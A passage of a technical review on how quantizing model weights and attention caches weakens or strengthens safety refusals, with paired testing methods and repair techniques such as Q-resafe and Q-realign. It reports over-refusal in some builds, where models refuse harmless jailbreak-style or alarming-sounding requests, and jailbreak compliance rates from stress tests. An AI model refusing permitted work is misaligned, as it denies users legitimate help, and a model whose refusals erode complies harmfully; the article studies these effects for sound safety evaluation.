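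Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks (34.8%, down from 45.0%), but it also refused more of the harmless look-alikes (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it isn't safer in any useful sense. It seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, whatever they ask for. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because Kaya did not preregister the comparison.

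Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift on harmful requests after correction for the number of tests. It refused far fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but this was another comparison outside the registered plan.

General damage to the models does not explain these results. MXFP4, the 4-bit format that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, worsened Qwen2.5-3B's predictions of ordinary text more than the default format did, yet lowered its forced-start compliance by only 0.7 points.

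### The same amount of error in other patterns

To separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern, Kaya subtracted each original weight matrix W from its rounded version. The difference, E, contains the error in every weight. Adding E to W in a 16-bit model reproduces the 4-bit build almost exactly, and the experimenter can change E before adding it.

The mirror build, W − E, reverses the sign of every error. Shuffled builds keep the same errors but exchange their places within each group of 64 weights. Gaussian builds replace them with random noise of the same overall size. Scaled builds, W + aE, use half or twice the real error. The next table gives the changes in compliance, for the two model-and-test combinations that had shown a shift:

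| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E in 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror, W − E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error, W + ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error, W + 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |

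The six random builds average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither significantly different from zero. The real error moved both models well beyond those averages, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the size of the error.

A simple approximation explains why the sign matters. For small errors, the change in a model's margin between refusing and complying is roughly

Δm ≈ a(g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + …),

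where E₁ is the error in the first weight, g₁ is the sensitivity of the margin to that weight, and a is the scaling factor. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and doubling the errors doubles it. With random errors, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and what remains can fall on either side of zero.

The remaining difference can still be several points. One Gaussian build of Llama complied 6.5 points more than the original, and one shuffled build complied 7.3 points less. Fragility therefore partly explains the difference, since a weight change of this size can shift refusals whatever produced it. The particular errors seem to determine the direction and size of the shift.

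The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled builds average −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift of −10.3. The real shift is the sum of a part that reverses when the errors do, (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0, and a part that stays the same, (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3. The second part suggests that Llama may shift somewhat towards refusal when disturbed, but six random builds per model are too few to determine the size of this effect.

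Other quantizers provide a more practical example. AWQ shifted Qwen by +4.8 points but Llama by only +1.0. Q4_K_M shifted neither significantly (−1.2 and +2.5), which fits the small changes Kadadekar found with that format. Extra bits don't explain its better result on Qwen, because an mlx-lm build with smaller groups used the same 5.00 bits per weight and shifted Qwen by +4.1. MXFP4 made Llama comply 16.0 points less, although its errors have almost nothing in common with those of the default format.

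Audits of two builds of the same model can therefore disagree and both be right. Kaya tested only three small models and nearly always had them choose the most likely token at each step, so the sizes of these shifts are weak evidence about other models.

### Refusal directions and safety neurons

If testers could find the damage inside the model, they wouldn't need to send it hundreds of harmful requests. The obvious place to look is the refusal direction, which researchers compute by averaging a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

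Weight quantization barely changes this direction. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared it before and after compression using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was between 0.99 and 0.996 for LLM.int8() and AWQ builds of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and between 0.34 and 0.90 for models compressed by pruning, which sets many weights to zero. They concluded that quantized models preserve the original model's safety, but they ran attack tests only on the pruned models.

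Kadadekar measured the refusal direction and refusal rate in AWQ and GPTQ builds. The direction's cosine similarity stayed above 0.97 in every build, even those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 points. So a high cosine similarity isn't evidence that a build still refuses.

Kadadekar also looked at the 5% of neurons in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the rest, a difference far too large to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in builds that lost their refusals and builds that kept them. The audit covered only 17 model-and-format combinations, including the uncompressed baselines, so it could have missed a modest connection between this ratio and the loss of refusals.

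One reason the cosine might be uninformative is that a direction can stay the same while harmful prompts move the model less far along it. Kaya measured that distance at the start of the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit build moved less far along the refusal direction than the original and the mirror build moved further, as one would expect. But the distance fell almost as much in a Gaussian build and the MXFP4 build, and neither became more compliant. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance and the behaviour were weakly related across 14 builds, but the doubled error, which produced the most refusals, moved the model the opposite way from what one would expect.

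Another internal measure has the same problem. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the 100 tokens that each layer is closest to expressing just before the reply starts, and counts those associated with danger or refusal. The score is the probability that a dangerous prompt yields more of these tokens than a harmless look-alike. Across six models, 8-bit rounding changed the score by at most about 0.01. In Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit rounding lowered it from 0.895 to about 0.854, but the share of harmful replies also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. The score may detect a weakness that other prompts would expose, but so far it has not predicted which builds fail.

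### What converters publish

Published comparisons of compressed models mostly report task scores, perplexity or KL divergence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a reference text, and a value of 6 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. KL divergence compares the original's probabilities p with the build's probabilities q at each position in a text:

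KL = Σ p log(p/q), averaged over positions.

If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the build gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence at that position is about 0.037. The most likely token is the same in both, so a server that always picks it would produce the same token with either.

The same KL figure can correspond to different rates of changed token choices, which makes it harder to choose between two builds. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely token changed grew roughly with the square root of KL, but the conversion factor varied fourfold across models and texts.

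Averaging causes much of this. Suppose every position in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text one position in 25 has a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.02 in the second, so the first should contain about five times as many changed choices. Someone who converts a model and measures KL on mathematics problems can't fairly compare the result with someone else's figure for encyclopedia articles.

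Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, works better than KL, but reports rarely include it. Felicio found that it nearly equals the share of changed choices, with a median ratio of 1.05. When the figures for two builds came from different models and texts, KL ranked the builds in the wrong order in 11% of cases, and total variation did so in 1%.

Some model cards report how often a build's answers match the original model's. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, searched the cards of 191 derivatives of Clef, a family of models that pick one answer from a fixed set, and found agreement figures on some of them, such as 96.9% for a Q4_K_M build. Agreement is more informative than accuracy, because answers that change from right to wrong can be offset in the accuracy score by others that change from wrong to right.

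All these measures are usually taken on ordinary text and tasks, so they can miss a change in refusals. Kaya's half-error build of Llama predicted harmless replies almost as well as the original, losing 0.005 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). It would probably have passed a perplexity check, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.8 percentage points lower.

There is little evidence about how converters test refusals. Kadadekar looked for public releases of raw refusals from several quantized versions of one model, all given the same prompts, and found none. That search covered research datasets, so individual converters may still publish refusal rates on their model cards.

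### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar proposes a cheaper check called the Refusal Template Stability Index, or RTSI. Safety-trained models tend to begin refusals with a few stock phrases, and in the audit these became less regular as refusals disappeared. The index combines four changes between the original and the build:

- the share of refusals that use the most common opening
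- the share of openings that are unique
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when they are more varied
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

The formula is

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄.

Each φ is the absolute size of one change, rescaled so that the smallest change in the audit is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlates with lost refusals. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk and scores of at least 0.40 as high risk. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points and refusals grew by an average of 68 tokens, which contributed to a score of 0.43.

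The index placed 23 of the 45 quantized builds in the low-risk group and flagged all ten builds with a serious hidden loss for further testing. The share of unique openings alone flagged nine of the ten, and the change in refusal rate alone flagged eight. The second result is odd because Kadadekar selected the ten partly by how far their refusal rates had fallen. Presumably the selection and the test counted refusals differently.

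These results come from the same 45 builds used to set the weights and the scale. Kadadekar left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights and scale from the others, and got the same result, but kept the same features and cut-offs throughout. On another set of builds, one extreme case could stretch the scale and push the others below 0.10. A model whose refusals vary more to begin with could also need different weights. Kadadekar advises recalibrating for a new software stack or judge family, models above 13 billion parameters, other languages and longer conversations.

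RTSI also saves less work than it seems to, because the tester still has to collect replies to harmful prompts from both models and can then just count the refusals.

### Comparing a build with its original

Kaya's design works as a direct test and doesn't need a large budget. All the logged runs, covering dozens of builds, took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

The tester gives the same prompts to the original model and the quantized build, using the same server program, template and generation settings. Otherwise, differences in the software can look like effects of quantization. When Blagojevich and Sunderland tested Clef without quantizing it, changing the server program, batch size or computing routine, or just restarting the server, altered up to 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. An 8-bit GGUF build altered about 1%, so the two effects would be hard to tell apart.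 The 4-bit builds altered 3.5% to 5.8%.

Long replies leave more room for small differences to grow. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite research in which changing only the server program shifted benchmark scores by as much as 16.6 points. They also cite a study by Patodiya in which reusing cached prompts made repeated runs diverge, while runs without reuse gave identical results. A tester should probably turn that reuse off.

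Next, the tester pairs the two replies to each prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B's 400 jailbreaks, the labels divide like this, with "refused" covering every reply that did not do what the prompt asked:

| | Build complied | Build refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original refused | 13 | 207 |

The net shift is (13 − 54)/400, a fall in compliance of 10.25 points. The churn, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, is (54 + 13)/400, or 16.75%.

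The exact McNemar test uses only the 67 prompts whose labels changed. If quantization had no overall effect, each label would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like 67 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 54 to 13 would then be about 4.5 in 10 million. If the split had been 34 to 33, just as many labels would have changed, but there would be no evidence of a shift. The same 4-bit build showed a similar pattern in the forced start, where 104 of 562 labels changed but the compliance rate stayed the same.

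Churn alone is therefore a poor sign of damage. An 8-bit build shows how much churn to expect from a harmless change. In the forced start, Kaya's 8-bit builds changed 3% to 10% of the labels, depending on the model, but moved the compliance rate by at most 1.2 points. Random sampling also changes labels. When the original Llama answered the same requests twice with sampling on, 18.9% of the labels differed, compared with 19.4% between an original run and a 4-bit run. If the 8-bit build shows as large a net shift as the 4-bit one, the tester should suspect the template, the server or the judge before the rounding.

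The number of prompts limits what the test can detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a conservative estimate of the smallest shift that a paired test can reliably find:

δ ≈ (z₁ + z₂)√(ρ/m),

where ρ is the churn and m is the number of prompts. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.8. With churn of 16.75%, 400 prompts can detect a shift of about 5.7 points and 100 prompts only one of about 11.5. Finding a 3-point shift would take nearly 1,500.

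A result that isn't significant does not prove that the build is unchanged. Kaya calls two models equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies within 5 points of zero. Testing many builds creates the opposite risk, that a shift appears by chance. A Q8_0 build of Llama had a compliance rate 2.8 points lower than its original (p = 0.027), but this was the smallest p-value from four tests, and correcting for all four raised it to 0.11.

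Testers then have to run the same paired comparison on harmless requests. These requests should include both plain questions that contain alarming words and requests written like jailbreaks, because Llama's over-refusal changed only on the jailbreak-style ones.

People also need to check the judge, and Kaya's method does this with few human labels. For each model, a labeller reviewed every pair of replies that the judge had labelled differently, plus 25 random pairs in which it had called both replies harmful and 25 in which it had called neither harmful. The labeller saw the replies in each pair in random order, without knowing which build had produced which.

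For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of replies rated harmful was 21.1% by the judge and 38.3% by the human labels. Many replies began to comply just before the 128-token limit cut them off, and the judge tended not to mark those as harmful. The checking method also makes the human estimate of a 19.4-point shift very uncertain. Pairs on which the judge's verdicts differed account for only about 4 of those points. Each of the 25 pairs from the group with no judged harm represents about 16 prompts, so a handful of labels accounts for most of the rest. Kaya was the only labeller, and a second person would make the estimate more credible.

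If the judge is a quantized model, as Kaya's was, quantization may have changed its verdicts. In *The Vulnerability Window*, one 4-bit version of a Qwen2.5-3B judge changed 37.6% of its decisions. Comparing its verdicts with the 16-bit judge's on a sample of the replies would show whether this has happened.

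## Quantization methods that preserve or restore refusals

Standard quantizers treat a lost refusal like any other error. GPTQ and similar methods minimise the reconstruction error ‖WX − ŴX‖², which measures how much rounding the weights W to Ŵ changes a layer's output on the calibration inputs X. If the method also rounds the inputs, the second term uses the rounded inputs. The formula doesn't measure how the model's text changes, so two errors of the same size count equally even if one swaps "large" for "big" and the other turns a refusal into an answer.

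Researchers have tried to supply the missing signal by patching the finished build, by leaving some weights unrounded and by changing the loss itself.

### Patching a finished build

*Q-resafe* starts with a quantized build and trains it to reply more like its original. Both models answer the same prompts. The method labels the original's reply as preferred and the build's reply as rejected, so nobody has to label anything by hand. It then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that minimises

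L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] ),

averaged over the prompts. Here y₊ is the original's reply and y₋ the build's, π is the probability that the patched model gives a reply, π₀ is the probability under the unpatched build, β is a fixed strength setting and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely and the build's becomes less likely.

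The labels depend on which model wrote a reply, regardless of whether the reply is safe. If the build refuses a harmless request that the original answered, training favours the answer, so the patch could also reduce over-refusal. But it also copies the original's mistakes.

The patch is a LoRA adapter, rounded to the low-bit format of the build and added to the build's weights. It changes only the weights with the highest values of |weight × gradient|, an estimate of how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. The ranking shifts during training, so the method recomputes it every 1,000 steps.

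The next table gives the percentage of harmful AdvBench requests that 4-bit models answered. The three comparison methods also train the model, here on harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset.

| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 16 bits | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| LLM-QAT (quantization-aware training) | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| AQLM (rounding, then fine-tuning) | 18.5 | 25.3 |
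| QLoRA | 42.3 | 39.4 |
| Patched build | 1.8 | 10.1 |

The repair also worked on requests outside the patching data. For Llama, it took 1.2 GPU-hours, and the patched build scored slightly higher than the original on a test of conversation quality.

The results give less support to the idea that a small set of weights controls refusals. Llama answered 1.8% of harmful requests when the patch could change 60% of the weights, 5.5% at 40% and 13.9% at 20%. Selecting weights saved training time but made the model no safer than ordinary DPO on all the weights (1.5% with DPO against 1.6% with the patch for LLM-QAT, and 2.4% with both for QLoRA).

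Much of the damage probably came from the training data and the test conditions. The test's system prompt told the model to always execute users' instructions. After training on ten harmful examples, the unquantized 16-bit Llama model answered 50.0% of harmful requests, compared with 71% to 85% for the quantized models. The paper gives no 16-bit figure for the harmless training data, so it can't show how much of the loss in the table came from rounding.

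AWQ involves no training and allows a cleaner comparison. On a test that varies the sampling settings to draw out harmful replies, the original Llama scored 25.1% and the 4-bit AWQ build scored 42.4%, so AWQ added about 17 points. One of the paper's tables overstates this effect by listing the 42.4% beside the original's 0.3% from an easier test. For the harder test, *Q-resafe* skipped the training, kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4, which brought the score back down to 25.0%.

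In the same paper, patching also reduced harmful compliance in three bitsandbytes formats, from 35.2% to 6.0% for FP4, from 23.9% to 5.5% for NF4, and from 19.2% to 5.2% for LLM.int8(). The 19.2% starting figure is surprisingly high, because LLM.int8() hardly changed how models answered harmful requests in English in the audit by Al Hakim and colleagues. Something other than rounding may have raised it.

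### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim and colleagues built a whole method, Critical Weight Protection, on leaving important weights unrounded. It gives each weight a safety score,

S = I_safe − β·I_gen,

where I_safe is the average squared gradient of the model's loss on 128 AdvBench requests, and I_gen is the same quantity on 128 general instructions. With β at 1, a weight with sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.1 and ranks below one with 0.4 and 0.1, which scores 0.3. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and applies AWQ to the others. It needs gradients but no training.

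The largest gains were in Korean and Arabic, where plain AWQ had done most harm. The figures are percentages of safe replies:

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
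| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Protection alone is unlikely to explain the Llama results. Keeping weights at their original values should bring the Korean figure back towards the original model's 15.2%, but it rose to 66.1%. The judge had marked 58% of the original model's Korean replies as irrelevant or nonsensical, so part of the gain may come from replies that became coherent. It is unclear why partial quantization would make replies more coherent, and a difference in software or prompt format between the runs would be a simpler explanation.

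In English, protection raised Llama's share of safe replies from 80.6% with plain AWQ to 90.3%, but changed Gemma's and Qwen's by only about one percentage point. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful prompts, protection lowered harmful compliance from 9.0% to 7.3% for Llama (5 prompts) and from 14.0% to 10.0% for Qwen (12 prompts), but raised it from 8.7% to 9.3% for Gemma (2 prompts).

Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits also gives up most of the memory that 4-bit quantization saves, because the build averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. An 8-bit build is smaller, and in the same study LLM.int8() did not lower the share of safe replies by more than 3.6 points in any language. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that level Llama complied with 6.7% of the HEx-PHI prompts, slightly fewer than with 60% protected, but its accuracy on multiple-choice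 safety questions fell from 76.5% to 73.8%.

It is also uncertain whether the score picks the right weights. Al Hakim and colleagues compared it on Llama with the scoring rule from *Q-resafe*. At every level of protection, their rule did better on HEx-PHI and the older rule did better on Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. Testing a build that keeps a random 60% of its weights would show whether the choice of weights matters. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since Kadadekar found extra rounding error around refusal-related neurons both in builds that kept their refusals and in builds that lost them.

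### Changing what the quantizer minimises

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed the loss instead and stored no extra bits. Their method rounds both weights and layer inputs to 4 bits, a harsher setting than the weight-only builds most people download. It rests on the identity

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X),

where T is any invertible matrix. Before rounding, T has no effect on the output. After rounding it does, because WT and T⁻¹X round differently from W and X. AWQ's scaling of channels is a simple case. The original weights stay frozen, and the method searches for the transformations that give the lowest loss.

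The loss compares the build with two models, the chat model that it came from and the base model, which is the version before instruction and safety training:

L = KL(chat ‖ build) − α·KL(base ‖ build).

The first term pulls the build towards the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The researchers set α to 0.75 and used 128 passages from WikiText-2 and no harmful prompts.

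This loss can reward a build for going too far. Suppose that after a harmful request the chat model has a 90% chance of refusing and the base model a 30% chance, with compliance as the only alternative:

| Build's chance of refusing | Pull term | Push term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.037 | 0.583 | −0.400 |
| 90%, the same as the chat model | 0 | 1.033 | −0.774 |
| 97% | 0.053 | 1.853 | −1.337 |

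The build that refuses too often gets the lowest loss, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the chance of refusing approaches 100%. According to the paper's appendix, an exact match with the chat model is optimal when α is 1 and the full vocabulary is used, but in this example the 97% build still has the lower loss. In practice, the method can adjust only the transformations, which limits how far the build can drift. But two variants that chose tokens differently broke down at α = 1, with perplexities above 69,000, while the published version stayed at 8.43.

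The main safety measure was accuracy on SafetyBench, which has about 11,400 multiple-choice questions. OSTQuant, the strongest competing method, also learns transformations but minimises only the difference from the chat model.

| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
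| Contrastive loss | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

GPTQ is a weak baseline because rounding the inputs had broken those models, with a perplexity of 61 for Llama-3.1-8B and over 3,000 for the other two. The gains over OSTQuant, a fair baseline, range from 0.3 to 2.6 points, and each score on this test has a standard error of about half a point. The largest gain may also be somewhat overstated, since the paper compares settings on the same model and benchmark, where α = 0.5 gave 58.1 and α = 1 gave 59.0.

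SafetyBench tests whether a model can pick the safe answer, not whether it declines a request. When Al Hakim and colleagues tested a GPTQ build of Llama-3.1-8B, its SafetyBench score fell by 42 points, but its share of safe replies in English fell by only 4.6 points. Wee and colleagues did run AdvBench attacks on Qwen2-7B, where their method had the lowest attack success rate.

Quantizing Llama-2-7B with this method took about 26 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, only slightly longer than the 22 minutes for OSTQuant, and the quantized model runs no slower. Perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41. The researchers tested models of up to 13 billion weights and left weight-only quantization for later work.

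### Restoring refusals in a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and *Q-realign* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) uses the later quantization step to restore them. The method first trains a linear classifier for each layer of the original model, using 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts. Each classifier learns a score w·h + b, computed from the layer's activations h, that is positive for harmful prompts. Training the classifiers takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and they work for any model fine-tuned from the same original.

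The method then quantizes the fine-tuned model with 200 calibration prompts, of which 150 are harmful. It learns how to scale each layer's inputs and where to clip its weights, with a different loss for each kind of prompt:

- For a harmless prompt, the loss is the usual reconstruction error.
- For a harmful prompt, it is λ·log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b))), where ĥ is the quantized activation and λ sets the weight of this term.

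With λ at 1, a harmful prompt adds 2.13 to the loss if its score is −2, but only 0.13 if its score is +2. The quantizer therefore moves harmful prompts back to the side of the boundary where the original model placed them.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, 10% of them harmful, and counted harmful replies to AdvBench requests. The calibration prompts came from a different collection. The competing repairs all change either the fine-tuning or the prompt.

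| Model | Fine-tuned (%) | Best competing repair (%) | Q-realign (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 15.0 | 8.7 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 | 9.8 | 4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 11.7 | 5.8 | −1.5 |

These builds use 8 bits for weights and inputs. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit inputs, Llama gave harmful replies to 13.6% of requests and its task accuracy fell by about 3 points. With 4 bits for both, the harmful share dropped to 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4%, close to guessing on a four-option test. The researchers rightly attribute the low harmful share to the model being broken.

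The paper is inconsistent about whether the fine-tuned baseline was quantized, so the benefit over plain 8-bit quantization is uncertain. Still, 8-bit rounding alone rarely changes refusals by anywhere near 35 points.

A hobbyist can run Q-realign, since a 7-billion-weight model needs only 7 GB of GPU memory and about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The researchers say the same card can handle models of up to 30 billion weights, though they tested none above 9 billion.

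### The missing test for over-refusal

None of the four studies tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their general tests use ordinary questions, on which an overcautious build would score almost normally. This is a serious gap because compression alone can strengthen refusals, according to earlier research cited by Prosvirnin and colleagues, and these methods are designed to strengthen them. Q-realign seems especially prone to overcaution. Its loss pushes harmful prompts across a boundary, and if its few harmless calibration prompts are ordinary tasks, nothing prevents "How do I kill a Python process?" from crossing too.

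The studies also lack a comparison with llama.cpp's k-quants. Refusal rates barely changed at Q4_K_M in Kadadekar's audit, so these methods have little to restore in that format.

### What common tools would have to add

All four papers present their methods as separate research code. That was their status at publication and doesn't rule out later adoption by llama.cpp, bitsandbytes, GPTQModel (a successor to AutoGPTQ) or LLM Compressor, the vLLM project's quantization library. The tests on bitsandbytes formats show only that the patch works on them, not that the library offers it. Each method would ask something different of a tool:

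| Method | Extra inputs | Extra computation | Change to the file or server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Q-resafe* patch | The original model and a set of prompts | Training on a GPU | None, if the patch keeps the build's format |
| Critical Weight Protection | Harmful and general prompts | Gradients for every weight | Mixed precision within a matrix |
| Contrastive loss | The base model | Learning the transformations | None for the weights, but the server must support 4-bit inputs |
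| Q-realign | Harmful prompts and classifiers for the original | Learning scales and clipping limits | None beyond the chosen bit width |

Critical Weight Protection fits llama.cpp worst, because GGUF assigns one format to a whole matrix. Protecting scattered weights would need a new storage format and new multiplication code. A cruder version could raise the precision of whole matrices, as the Q4_K_M mix already does, but it would need its own safety tests.

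The contrastive loss would fit more easily into LLM Compressor, which already rescales weights and inputs before rounding. But it needs a base model, and OpenAI published none for gpt-oss. For Q-realign, someone would have to maintain a set of classifiers for each popular original model, and the tool would have to know which original a fine-tuned model came from.

Another drawback of a patch is that it corrects the errors of only one quantizer at one setting. Kaya found that two 4-bit formats can have almost unrelated errors, so an uploader with twenty builds of a model would probably have to train and test twenty patches.

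## Compressing the attention cache in inference servers

A server can load the original weights at full precision and still weaken a model's refusals, because many servers can also compress the KV cache, which holds a key and a value vector for every token in each layer. To produce the next token, a layer computes a third vector, the query q, and takes a weighted sum of the stored values:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d),

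where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of the vectors. Everything a system prompt contributes to a reply passes through these keys and values, so damage to them can weaken an instruction even though its text is unchanged.

The cache grows with every token. Llama-3.1-8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers, or about 131,000 bytes per token at two bytes per number. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues explain in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that storing the cache in an 8-bit format halves its size, so the server can handle more users or longer conversations.

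### Shared and separate scales

Cache quantization uses the same kind of rounding as weight quantization, but the server has to do it during the conversation. Each position in a key or value vector is a channel, and a few channels usually have much wider ranges than the rest.

Suppose one channel runs from −8 to 8 and another from −0.25 to 0.25. Four bits give 16 levels, or 15 steps. A shared scale must cover a range of 16, so each step is 16/15, or about 1.07, and every value in the narrow channel rounds to zero. With its own scale, the narrow channel has steps of 0.5/15, or about 0.033, and a value of 0.20 no longer rounds to zero.

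Quantizers differ in how many numbers share a scale:

- Per-tensor: one scale covers all the keys in a layer, which erases the narrow channel.
- Per-token: each token's key has its own scale. The narrow channel is still erased wherever the wide one has a large value.
- Per-channel: each channel has its own scale, so both survive.
- Grouped: a set of neighbouring channels, often 64, shares a scale. The narrow channel survives if the wide one is in another group.

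Finer scales cost some memory, about 3% of the cache for groups of 64.

### Refusals from 8 bits down to 2

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. They tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts from five collections. A classifier, WildGuard, labelled the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200. The main measure is ConditionalFlip, the share of the original's refusals that turn into compliance:

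ConditionalFlip = (requests the original refused and the compressed model answered) / (requests the original refused).

The table gives this percentage for six of the models on the 520 AdvBench requests, with per-token scales:

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
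| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

The collapse starts at 6 bits in Qwen-2.5-7B but only at 2 bits in Llama and Gemma, so no low setting is safe for every model.

The paper's best-known example is Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose only from 5.22 to 5.37. But this measure, ConditionalFlip, counts lost refusals and ignores new ones. Mistral stopped refusing about 50 requests and started refusing about 44 others, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. A McNemar test would find no evidence of a net shift. Mixtral-8x7B has a ConditionalFlip of 10.6% at 4 bits, but its overall refusal rate stayed at 72.7%.

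Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a loss that perplexity understates. At 3 bits, its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6%, while its perplexity rose by about a quarter.

Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals collapsed, but anyone who checked the model would have noticed, because its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused 97.2% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 4.8%, which is hard to reconcile with its answering 90% of harmful ones. One explanation is that much of its output was garbled and the classifier labelled it inconsistently. However, two human annotators who were told to count garbled replies as refusals got almost the same ConditionalFlip, which is evidence against that explanation.

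### Per-Channel Reduction

To find out where the damage happens, Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen-2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone flipped 68.8% of refusals. In Gemma-2-9B, no single layer flipped more than 5.4%. They call the layer with the highest flip rate the critical layer, and there they measure Per-Channel Reduction (PCR):

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales) / (flip rate with one scale for the layer).

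Separate scales removed every flip for Gemma, giving it a PCR of 100%. Qwen's PCR is 54.5%, so separate scales would still leave a flip rate of about 31%.

A similar formula for the rounding error shows what PCR is meant to detect. If R is the widest range in the layer and R_c the range of a channel that matters for refusals, separate scales remove a share of the squared error equal to

1 − (average of R_c²) / R².

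In the example above, this would be 1 − (0.5/16)², or 99.9%, if refusals depended on the narrow channel. It would be zero if they depended on the wide channel, because that channel already sets the shared scale.

The paper distinguishes three ways for refusals to fail:

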